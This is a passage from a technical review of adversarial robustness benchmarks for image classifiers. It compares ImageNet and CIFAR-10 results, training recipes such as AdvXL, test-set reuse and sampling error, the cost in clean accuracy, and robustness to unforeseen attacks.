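Early ImageNet results are hard to compare with later ones. Logit pairing, for instance, was tested against targeted attacks at a radius of 16/255. The networks below were all tested against AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 validation images. Salman and colleagues trained the first two, and Liu and colleagues trained the first Swin-L.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
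|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 25 million | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| WRN-50-2 | 2020 | 69 million | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 104 million | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 2023 | 198 million | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| Swin-L (Liu) | 2023 | 197 million | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L (MIMIR) | 2023 | 197 million | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 2024 | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% |

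ViT, the basic vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. Swin and XCiT, two later transformers, change how information passes between patches. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) compared three designs and chose XCiT because its changes improved adversarial training most. ConvNeXt is a ResNet redesigned with some ideas from Swin.

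The MIMIR network has the highest score in Croce's table as stored on 22 May 2026, but it beats Liu's Swin-L by only six of the 5,000 images. MeanSparse, which lost its apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack, doesn't help on ImageNet either. In the table, Liu's Swin-L scores 58.92% with MeanSparse and 59.56% without it. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet networks also lose clean accuracy, by an average of 8.52 points compared with ordinary networks of the same design.

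The 71.0% network is not in Croce's table. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained it with a method they call AdvXL, mostly on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The captions are free text rather than class labels, so they used a text network from CLIP-style training to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network then learned to produce similar numbers for an attacked version of the image.

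AdvXL saves computation by training mostly on small images with weak attacks. Its largest network was trained on 5.12 billion images at 84×84 pixels with a two-step attack, then 38.4 million at 224×224 with a three-step attack, and finally 6.4 million at 336×336. In total, this took about 12 times as much computation as training Liu's Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

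Smaller runs show where the gain came from. This table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255 and lists the networks in order of size within each dataset. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 13 million images in 19,000 classes.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Images seen in first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 54.7% |
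| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling laws, in which a larger network needs more training images to be worthwhile.

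### Wide residual networks

The CIFAR-10 finding that wide residual networks are the best choice did not carry over to ImageNet. The highest-ranked one in Croce's ImageNet table, RaWideResNet-101-2, is in 17th place with 48.94% robust accuracy. The 16 models above it are all transformers, ConvNeXts or combinations of the two. One of them, a ConvNeXt-T with 49.46%, has only 29 million parameters.

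Better training explains part of the difference. Croce's table includes a Swin-B from 2022 with 38.30% and one from 2023 with 56.16%, so the same design gained about 18 points. Comparisons within a single training recipe are more informative. In the figures Singh and colleagues collected, one recipe gave nearly equal results for a ResNet-50 (35.54%) and a ViT-S of similar size (36.56%). Debenedetti's recipe gave 37.88% for ViT-S, a basic transformer, and did better with two newer designs, reaching 41.78% for XCiT-S12 and 44.40% for ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional.

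The ranking of architectures also changes with scale. Wang, Li and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and ViT networks with the same two-stage method and tested them with 20-step PGD. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. With 400 million added web images and larger networks, ViT-L led ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. But the method may favour ViT, since it relies on training with shrunken images. Swin could not be trained this way without changes, because its last layers would have received a 3×3 grid of features, smaller than its 7×7 windows.

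Networks that do well on ImageNet have no clear advantage on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-B that was already robust on ImageNet at 8/255, adapted its first layers to small images and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. It reached 58.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 67.31% for a WRN-28-10 trained with synthetic images. Longer or better-tuned training could narrow the gap. Image size is one likely reason the datasets differ. With 16×16 patches, a transformer divides an ImageNet photograph into 196 pieces but a CIFAR-10 image into only four, so it needs much smaller patches for CIFAR-10.

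### Pretraining and heavy augmentation

Heavy augmentation makes large random changes to the training images. The usual set for ImageNet is mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), RandAugment (which applies random distortions) and Random Erasing (which is similar to cutout). On CIFAR-10, such augmentation had helped mainly when combined with weight averaging. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found that robust transformers on ImageNet did better with light augmentation, and that ConvNeXt training failed with heavy augmentation.

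Singh and colleagues got past this by starting from networks that had already had ordinary training on ImageNet. Such a network has no robustness, but it starts adversarial training with a low loss on clean images. They then added one change at a time. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and each row includes the changes above it:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
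|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Pretrained weights | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Pretraining improved every network by 4.5 to 9.9 points without any new images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave no further benefit, so the better starting point seems to matter more than the extra images. Heavy augmentation added about five points to the ConvNeXts and almost nothing to the ViTs. Singh and colleagues think the ViTs need longer training to benefit from it. The last row fits that view but doesn't prove it, because they did not also train for 300 epochs with light augmentation.

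In both designs, the stem, or first stage of the network, normally cuts the image into separate patches. The convolutional stem instead applies a few small, overlapping filters. In the first row it added only 0.5 points to ConvNeXt-T, but it raised the network's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 2 from 28.9% to 40.2%. Training had not included ℓ2 attacks, and Singh and colleagues could not explain the size of this gain.

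Some training settings that mattered on CIFAR-10 made little difference in these ImageNet experiments. Averaging the weights had little or no effect. Changing the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.005 moved robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points, although raising it to 0.5 lowered ConvNeXt-T's by 20 points. Training also needed fewer attack steps than the ten common on CIFAR-10. A ConvNeXt-T with the stem reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one step and 47.5% with two. In the 300-epoch runs, a third step added 0.7 points. The smaller perturbation radius probably helps, because a few steps are enough to cross it.

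### Synthetic images or real ones?

Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from synthetic images, but the large gains on ImageNet came from real photographs. In the AdvXL experiments, adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L's accuracy by 1.4 points with the same amount of training, and training longer on the larger set added another 2.2 points. DataComp-1B is about a thousand times as large as the ImageNet training set, and the 50 million synthetic images outnumber the original CIFAR-10 photographs by the same ratio.

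These results support the general lesson that robust training benefits from more images. They don't show whether a generator trained only on ImageNet's photographs would help as much as one trained only on CIFAR-10's did. The TinyImageNet results give reason to doubt that it would, because a generator trained only on that dataset helped far less than one trained on all of ImageNet. Information from outside the training set may therefore matter more when there are many classes. The 71.0% network had a great deal of such information from DataComp-1B, so it can't be fairly compared with Liu's Swin-L, which used only ImageNet's training images.

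### Early stopping and loss functions

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on ImageNet when they continued training a released network that had been trained with older methods. In newer work, Singh and colleagues trained six designs for 300 epochs, and all six were 2.0 to 5.7 points more robust than after 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, longer training without added images had lowered even the best checkpoint's accuracy.

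Singh and colleagues still kept the most robust checkpoint, chosen on 4,000 images separate from the test set. They did not report the last checkpoint's accuracy, so the benefit of stopping early is unknown for these networks. It may have been small, since several checkpoints of the larger networks had nearly the same robust accuracy under a one-step attack, and the researchers needed a ten-step attack to choose between them. Overfitting should be even less of a problem for AdvXL's largest network, which was trained on each web image only about four times.

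The small lead of TRADES over plain PGD training is harder to check on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss throughout, and so did Wang, Li and colleagues on labelled images. Their results show that plain adversarial training can reach high scores on ImageNet, but not whether TRADES would do better. For web images, AdvXL changed both the loss and the data, so its gains can't be attributed to the loss alone.

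### Quantity and quality of training data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It used a much broader definition of an attack, which covered random noise, geometric patterns laid over the image, inserted objects, common image corruptions and artistic versions of the same objects. None of these attacks used the network's gradients, and the changes had no size limit. The results are therefore weak evidence about accuracy under AutoAttack, on which an ordinary ResNet-50 scores zero.

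Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a change causes the model to misclassify. Across the models, it fell slowly as the number of training images x grew:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}x$$

By this formula, a model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images has a success rate of about 36%, and one trained on a thousand times as many has about 27%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a much larger fall of 13.4 points. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), and each fit accounts for only one of the two factors.

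Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that data quality matters more than quantity. Their main evidence is DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels on a carefully selected set of images. Its largest model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images, taken from the web. Many CLIP models, also trained on web images, were less robust than the formula predicts for the size of their datasets.

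DINOv2's lead suggests that data selection helps, but DINOv2 was also trained differently from those models, so selection may not be the reason. Dataset size also appears to matter, because a given CLIP design was almost always more robust when trained on a larger dataset. A better test of selection would be to train one design by one method on selected and unselected datasets of the same size. AdvXL doesn't provide that test, because when it switched from one web dataset to a more heavily filtered one, it also used a larger network and twice as many training images.

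### What few groups can afford to test

Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours, more than three months on a machine with eight A100s. They still had to leave out Swin and XCiT, did not test which of the heavy augmentations mattered, and could not repeat their full search for a good stem on ConvNeXt-B. Wang, Li and colleagues tested most of their design choices only on ViT-B, which is less than a tenth the size of their final network. The reversal between ConvNeXt and ViT suggests that a choice that works at that size may not be the best one for a network with a billion parameters.

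The CIFAR-10 record now also requires a lot of computation. It took about 10²¹ operations, while Wang, Li and colleagues give about 6 × 10²⁰ for their largest ImageNet network. The two groups count operations differently, so the comparison is rough. The datasets differ more in how much computation ordinary experiments need. A small CIFAR-10 network can train in minutes, which let researchers fit scaling laws to hundreds of networks and repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. Singh and colleagues give a single accuracy for each ImageNet network, so some of their differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

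Training takes so much compute that researchers also reuse the same few networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) generated its test images with robust ConvNeXt and Swin networks. It then looked for other robust classifiers to compare among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench, but had to exclude seven because they were the generating networks themselves, smaller versions of them, or models built on their weights.

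## Does a CIFAR-10 score hold for new images and repeated runs?

Researchers have tested defences on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for most of a decade. Each group keeps the ideas that raise its score on these images, and other groups build on those ideas. Some of the gains could therefore come from adaptive overfitting, in which repeatedly choosing methods by their score on one test set raises that score without raising accuracy on other images of the same kind. Even without adaptive overfitting, a score depends partly on which images are in the test set and on the random numbers used in training.

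### A second CIFAR-10 test set

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested existing networks on about 2,000 new images to check for adaptive overfitting. They took the images from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and copied the original selection process as closely as they could. Tiny Images sorts its pictures by search keyword, so they found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and matched the 25 most common keywords in each class. This matters because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber", rather than one for an ordinary passenger plane. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates using the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear ones. They also removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

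All 30 networks were less accurate on the new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added newer networks and a new ImageNet test set. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for clean accuracy:

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
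| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.69\times\text{original accuracy}-72.7\%$$

The newest and highest-scoring networks lost the least accuracy, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning to the test set had produced the gains, those networks should have lost the most. The preserved ranking is better evidence than the slope of 1.69, which is partly arithmetic. The same proportional rise in errors takes fewer points of accuracy from a network that starts with few errors. The best network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features classifier did not quite double.

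### Why did accuracy fall?

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the much larger populations of images they represent. The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting, the second measures the effect of any difference between the populations, and the third measures chance variation from drawing the new images. Chance alone changes accuracy on 2,000 images by only about one percentage point.

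The ImageNet experiment suggests that the difference between the populations matters most. Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and asked paid workers which ones showed a given class. They then built three test sets of 10,000 images from the same candidates, using different rules:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy |
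|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy differed by 14 points between them. Workers selected the original images 71% of the time and those in the matched set slightly more often, yet accuracy still fell by 11.8 points on the matched set, so the workers' choices don't explain the whole drop.

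Adaptive overfitting could also have lowered every network's accuracy by about the same amount without changing their ranking. A network with no errors on the old images would still misclassify 3.7% of the new ones, according to the formula for CIFAR-10. Those errors could come from harder images or from a constant amount of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that only a test set split off from the original collection and kept hidden could distinguish between these causes.

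They also found that about 800 of the original test images were near-copies of training images. Networks classified almost all of these correctly, which raised clean accuracy by at most one point. Robust overfitting could make the effect on robust accuracy larger. Wu and colleagues' overfitted ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. If its robust accuracy on the near-copies were also 84%, they would raise the test figure by about 3.6 points. This is an upper estimate because the near-copies are not identical to the training images, and the effect would be smaller for a network stopped early.

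### Why reuse does so little harm

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set causes so little overfitting partly because the networks researchers compare tend to make the same mistakes. If two networks differ on only a few images, neither can get far ahead by luck on the test set. The paper also cites Yadav and Bottou, who found no overfitting on a new MNIST test set.

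Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set raises CIFAR-10 scores. They combined CIFAR-10's training and test images and repeatedly drew new training, validation and test sets. In each run they trained a network with 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the combination that did best on the validation images with the one that did best on the test images. Across eight network designs, choosing on the test set brought no gain in 48% of runs. The average gain was roughly half the standard deviation between runs, and the ranking of the designs stayed essentially the same when all were tuned the same way.

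This agrees with the small effect that Rice and colleagues found when they chose checkpoints on the test set. But Fregonara and colleagues did not use adversarial training, and 30 combinations are far fewer than a whole field tries over several years. It is also still unfair to compare a network tuned on the test set with one that was not.

### Robust accuracy on new images

Recht and colleagues included Mądry's adversarially trained network in their CIFAR-10 test, and its clean accuracy on the original and new images followed almost exactly the same trend as that of ordinary networks. Robustness to small perturbations therefore did not protect its clean accuracy when the images changed. Testing whether robust accuracy carries over requires attacking the new images too. Croce and colleagues did this with AutoAttack on several variants of CIFAR-10 and found that networks with higher robust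 accuracy on the original images also had higher robust accuracy on the variants.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 706 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they used four other image collections: CIFAR-10.1 (Recht's new test set), CIFAR-10.2 (a similar set), CINIC (images from a different source) and CIFAR-10-R (drawings and other artistic versions of the objects). They also corrupted the original test images in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. Robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ radius fell by 18 points on average, by 30 with fog and by 38 on CIFAR-10-R.

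The table shows five of the networks. The "changed images" column averages the results for the new collections and the corruptions.

| Network | Original images | Changed images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's WRN-70-16 | 70.76% | 44.49% | 63% |
| Carmon's WRN-28-10 | 59.80% | 36.74% | 61% |
| Rice's WRN-34-20 | 53.52% | 32.07% | 60% |
| TRADES | 52.68% | 31.68% | 60% |
| Wong's random-start FGSM | 43.33% | 25.35% | 59% |

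Li and colleagues see diminishing returns because the most robust networks lose the most points. But all five networks keep about the same share of their original scores, and the best one keeps slightly more.

For the four other collections, the average robust accuracy follows a line:

$$\text{new robust accuracy}=0.64\times\text{original robust accuracy}-6.3\%$$

The line accounts for 99% of the variation between networks (R² = 0.99). It predicts 21.9% for Mądry's network and 40.9% for the leading WRN-94-16, so the 29.7-point rise on the leaderboard would shrink to 19.0 points. Adaptive overfitting would produce a slope below 1, but drawings and images from other sources would probably lower the slope even without overfitting. CIFAR-10.1 is a better test because Recht and colleagues built it to match the original. On that set alone R² is also 0.99, so hardly any network can have gained much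 more than the others from the particular images in the original test set. However, Carmon's extra training photographs and CIFAR-10.1 both came from Tiny Images, so the training data may have included some CIFAR-10.1 images unless someone removed the overlap.

The original score is a less reliable guide to robustness on noisy images. A WRN-28-10 trained with helper-based adversarial training had 60.98% robust accuracy on the original images but lost 46 points when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

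Li and colleagues also kept the original images and changed the attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 again fell by 18 points, averaged over six attacks that the networks had not been trained against. The original score predicted results well for other ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks (R² = 0.98) but less well for attacks without these limits, such as colour changes (R² = 0.62).

### How large is the sampling error?

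A test set is a sample, so its score would differ somewhat from that of another sample of the same kind. If a network's true robust accuracy is p, the standard error of a score on n randomly chosen images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of such scores lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. For the leading score of 73.71%, the formula gives:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% interval |
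|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.44 points | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.62 points | ±1.2 points |
| 2,500 | 0.88 points | ±1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.39 points | ±2.7 points |

Sampling error is far too small to explain the 29.7-point rise since Mądry's network, but it is large compared with the gaps between neighbours on the RobustBench leaderboard. The 13 networks ranked 38th to 50th all score between 57.09% and 58.09%. At that level the 95% interval for a single score is about ±1.0 points, so their order is weak evidence of how they would rank on new images.

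### Comparing two networks on the same images

RaWideResNet scores 71.07% and Wang's WRN-70-16 scores 70.69%, a gap of 0.38 points. If each network had been tested on its own random set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be 0.64 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.9 to 1.6. The gap would then be weak evidence that RaWideResNet is better.

But both networks were tested on the same images, so a hard image counts against both and cancels out. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* credits Yadav and Bottou with pointing out that such a paired comparison can give a narrower interval. It depends only on the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. The counts in this table are invented, except that they add up to the two real scores:

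| Invented example | WRN-70-16 right | WRN-70-16 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet right | 6,888 | 219 |
| RaWideResNet wrong | 181 | 2,712 |

"Right" means that the network withstands the attack on that image. The attack produces a different perturbation for each network, but it starts from the same photograph, so the results still form pairs. If b and c are the two counts on which the networks disagree, the standard error of the gap is

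$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 219 and c = 181, the paired standard error is 0.20 points, less than a third of the unpaired one. The 95% interval for the gap is −0.01 to 0.77 points, which only just includes zero. With the same gap, the interval would be −0.24 to 1.00 points if the networks disagreed on 1,000 images, and it would exclude zero if they disagreed on fewer than about 375.

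The leaderboard doesn't list which images each network gets right, so readers can't do this calculation from the published scores. But RobustBench distributes the weights of many networks, so researchers can do it for those by running AutoAttack and saving the result for each image.

### Training the same network again

A paired comparison accounts for the choice of images but not for randomness in training. Two runs of the same method start from different random weights and use the images in a different order, so they produce slightly different networks. In the experiments described earlier, the standard deviation between runs was 0.23 points for the DeepMind group's WRN-28-10 without added images and 0.12 points for Wang's with synthetic images. The difference between two single runs varies more, with standard deviations of about 0.33 and 0.17 points respectively.

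Selecting the best run makes this worse. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best of ten runs is on average about 0.35 points above the mean, which is almost as large as RaWideResNet's lead. Fregonara and colleagues cite a study in which Picard tried up to 10,000 random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most runs were similar, but it was easy to find seeds that gave much better or worse results.

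RobustBench gives one score per network and no error range. This is understandable for the largest networks, because few groups can train one of them five times. Smaller networks need much less computation. For these, Fregonara and colleagues recommend repeating the training with different data splits and seeds and estimating how often one method beats the other, a measure from Bouthillier and colleagues. Repeating AutoAttack matters much less. When Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on one WRN-28-10, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 points.

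### Testing on part of the test set

Some researchers save computation by attacking fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the 2026 paper that shortens AutoAttack, also uses only a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its scores are 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, which the paper attributes to the shorter attack. The choice of images could also explain the difference, since the score on a random quarter is typically about 0.8 points above or below the score on the full set.

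The paper replaces the last layer of existing robust networks with one that compares distances between features, and reports that this raises the WRN-94-16 from 74.1% to 76.4%. On 2,500 images, that gain is about 57 images. This is within the sampling error of an unpaired comparison, whose 95% interval would be about ±2.4 points. A paired comparison could distinguish the gain from chance if the old and new versions gave different results on fewer than about 850 images, which seems likely because only the last layer has changed. Sampling error is therefore probably not the main doubt. The gain depends more on whether the paper's adaptive attack was strong enough, because the new layer makes sudden jumps that hide gradients.

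## What does a robustness score leave out?

Robust accuracy measures how well a network performs against one kind of attacker, who can change every pixel value slightly but can't warp the image or change its colours freely. It doesn't show how much accuracy on unaltered images the network lost in becoming robust. Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter, and some doubt that the benchmark's attacker resembles anyone who would attack a real system.

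### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, but not what the same architecture would score after ordinary training. A reader who sees 84% can't tell whether the defence cost two points or ten. For *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Bunzel estimated this cost for 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. One comparison uses the best undefended model on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Another uses an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives mean losses in percentage points:

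| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best undefended model | Loss against matched architecture | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

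The accuracy gap between a robust network and the best undefended model reflects differences in design, size and training data as well as the effect of the defence. On ImageNet the best undefended model is CoCa, with 91.0% accuracy. It was trained on billions of images outside ImageNet, while 29 of the 30 robust networks used no extra data.

Matching the architecture is fairer, but about half of the matches are approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related network instead, such as WRN-40-8 for WRN-70-16. These substitutions make little difference on CIFAR-10, because undefended wide residual networks all score about 95% or 96%.

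The proxy baselines for CIFAR-100 seem to be wrong. The top model, a WRN-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a listed loss of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. An undefended WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the top model's real loss is probably closer to six points. The 14.0 points from exact matches are therefore a better estimate than 17.5, although they come from only ten models.

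Other choices make the loss of accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data that their undefended baselines did not have. Many of the ImageNet baselines use the original weights from a standard software library, although newer training methods give the same architectures higher accuracy.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same loss on ImageNet. Across eleven architectures, adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy from 82% to 74%. It also made the networks rely mainly on shape, as people do, which is a benefit that robust accuracy doesn't measure. When an image combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, the robust networks relied on shape in 72% of their decisions and the ordinary ones in 29%.

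Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of all images, an undefended network gets every altered image wrong, and all mistakes are equally costly. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by g and has robust accuracy r, it reduces the total number of mistakes when

$$q>\frac{g}{g+r}$$

For the average ImageNet model, with g = 8.5 and r = 46.7, attackers would have to alter more than 15% of images before the defence prevented more errors than it caused. The figure is 12% for the average CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks and only about 3% for the leading WRN-94-16, if an undefended version would score 96.0%, as WRN-28-10 does. The most robust CIFAR-10 models thus now lose much less accuracy relative to the protection they give, although a single successful attack can matter far more than many ordinary mistakes.

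### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack used in training. On MNIST, Mądry's network withstood small changes to every pixel but failed when an attacker changed four pixels completely. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) looked for similar gaps on CIFAR-10 by testing 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, and changes to the compressed version of an image.

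Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each network with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against the attack in question:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{network's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{specialist's accuracy under the attack}}$$

A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the specialist has 60%. The best average score was 67.76, for a WRN-28-10 trained against three distance limits at once with extra photographs, but no network scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. The specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every network was at most 3.3% accurate under some attack, compared with 10% for random guessing.

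That result may be too pessimistic because some of the attacks are very strong. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to a radius of about 0.1, three times the usual one, and even the usual radius can make some objects unrecognisable. The average score is less sensitive to a few extreme attacks.

Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best score against elastic warping, which bends the image smoothly, was 38.48. Shifting the edge of a bird by one pixel barely changes how the picture looks to a person, but it can turn a dark pixel bright, which is a larger change than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows.

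Some changes that raised the leaderboard score did not consistently help against this wider set of attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes, the two smaller ones generally had higher average scores than the two larger ones. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but had no consistent effect on the worst score. In one set of experiments, the images made networks more robust to most attacks but clearly less robust to colour shifts and one of the pixel-moving attacks.

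For ImageNet, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper they later expanded, built attacks that imitate visible effects. One adds snow and uses PGD to choose the brightness of each flake. Others warp the image, lay a wood-grain pattern over it or cover it with coloured polygons (the kaleidoscope attack). A study with human participants checked that the changes left the objects recognisable. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255, the average over eight of these attacks, and results for three of them:

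| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | Average of eight | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
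| DINOv2 ViT-L, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

Robustness to ℓ∞ changes carries over to other changes to some extent. An undefended ConvNeXt about as large as the one in the table averaged 9.7% on the eight attacks, less than half of the defended network's 22.3%. But better ordinary training can achieve as much. The undefended ConvNeXt-V2-L beat the defended ConvNeXt-B on five of the eight attacks, and DINOv2, also undefended, had the highest average in the table with little ℓ∞ robustness. A ranking by ℓ∞ accuracy can therefore differ greatly from a ranking by robustness to other changes. The comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, because ConvNeXt-V2-L and DINOv2 are larger than the defended network and learned from more images.

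Training against larger ℓ∞ attacks can make a network less robust to other kinds of attack. In the paper's earlier version, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at several radii and, like Dai's group, scored them relative to specialists. Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on six other kinds of attack fell from 42.3 to 31.8, and clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.8%. The networks had overfitted to one type of attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave a higher average on the other six, up to 50.7.

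Varied training images can help against attacks the defender doesn't know in advance. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other complex patterns. This raised average accuracy under their attacks from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy by almost three points.

### Are the benchmark's changes too easy to detect?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* bases its objection to AutoAttack's 8/255 radius on tests of a simple detector. The detector uses the Fourier transform, which re-expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A classifier then learns which pattern strengths are typical of attacked images. The table shows how often an attack both fooled an undefended WRN-28-10 and escaped this detector:

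| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | ImageNet, 128 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% | 41.3% |

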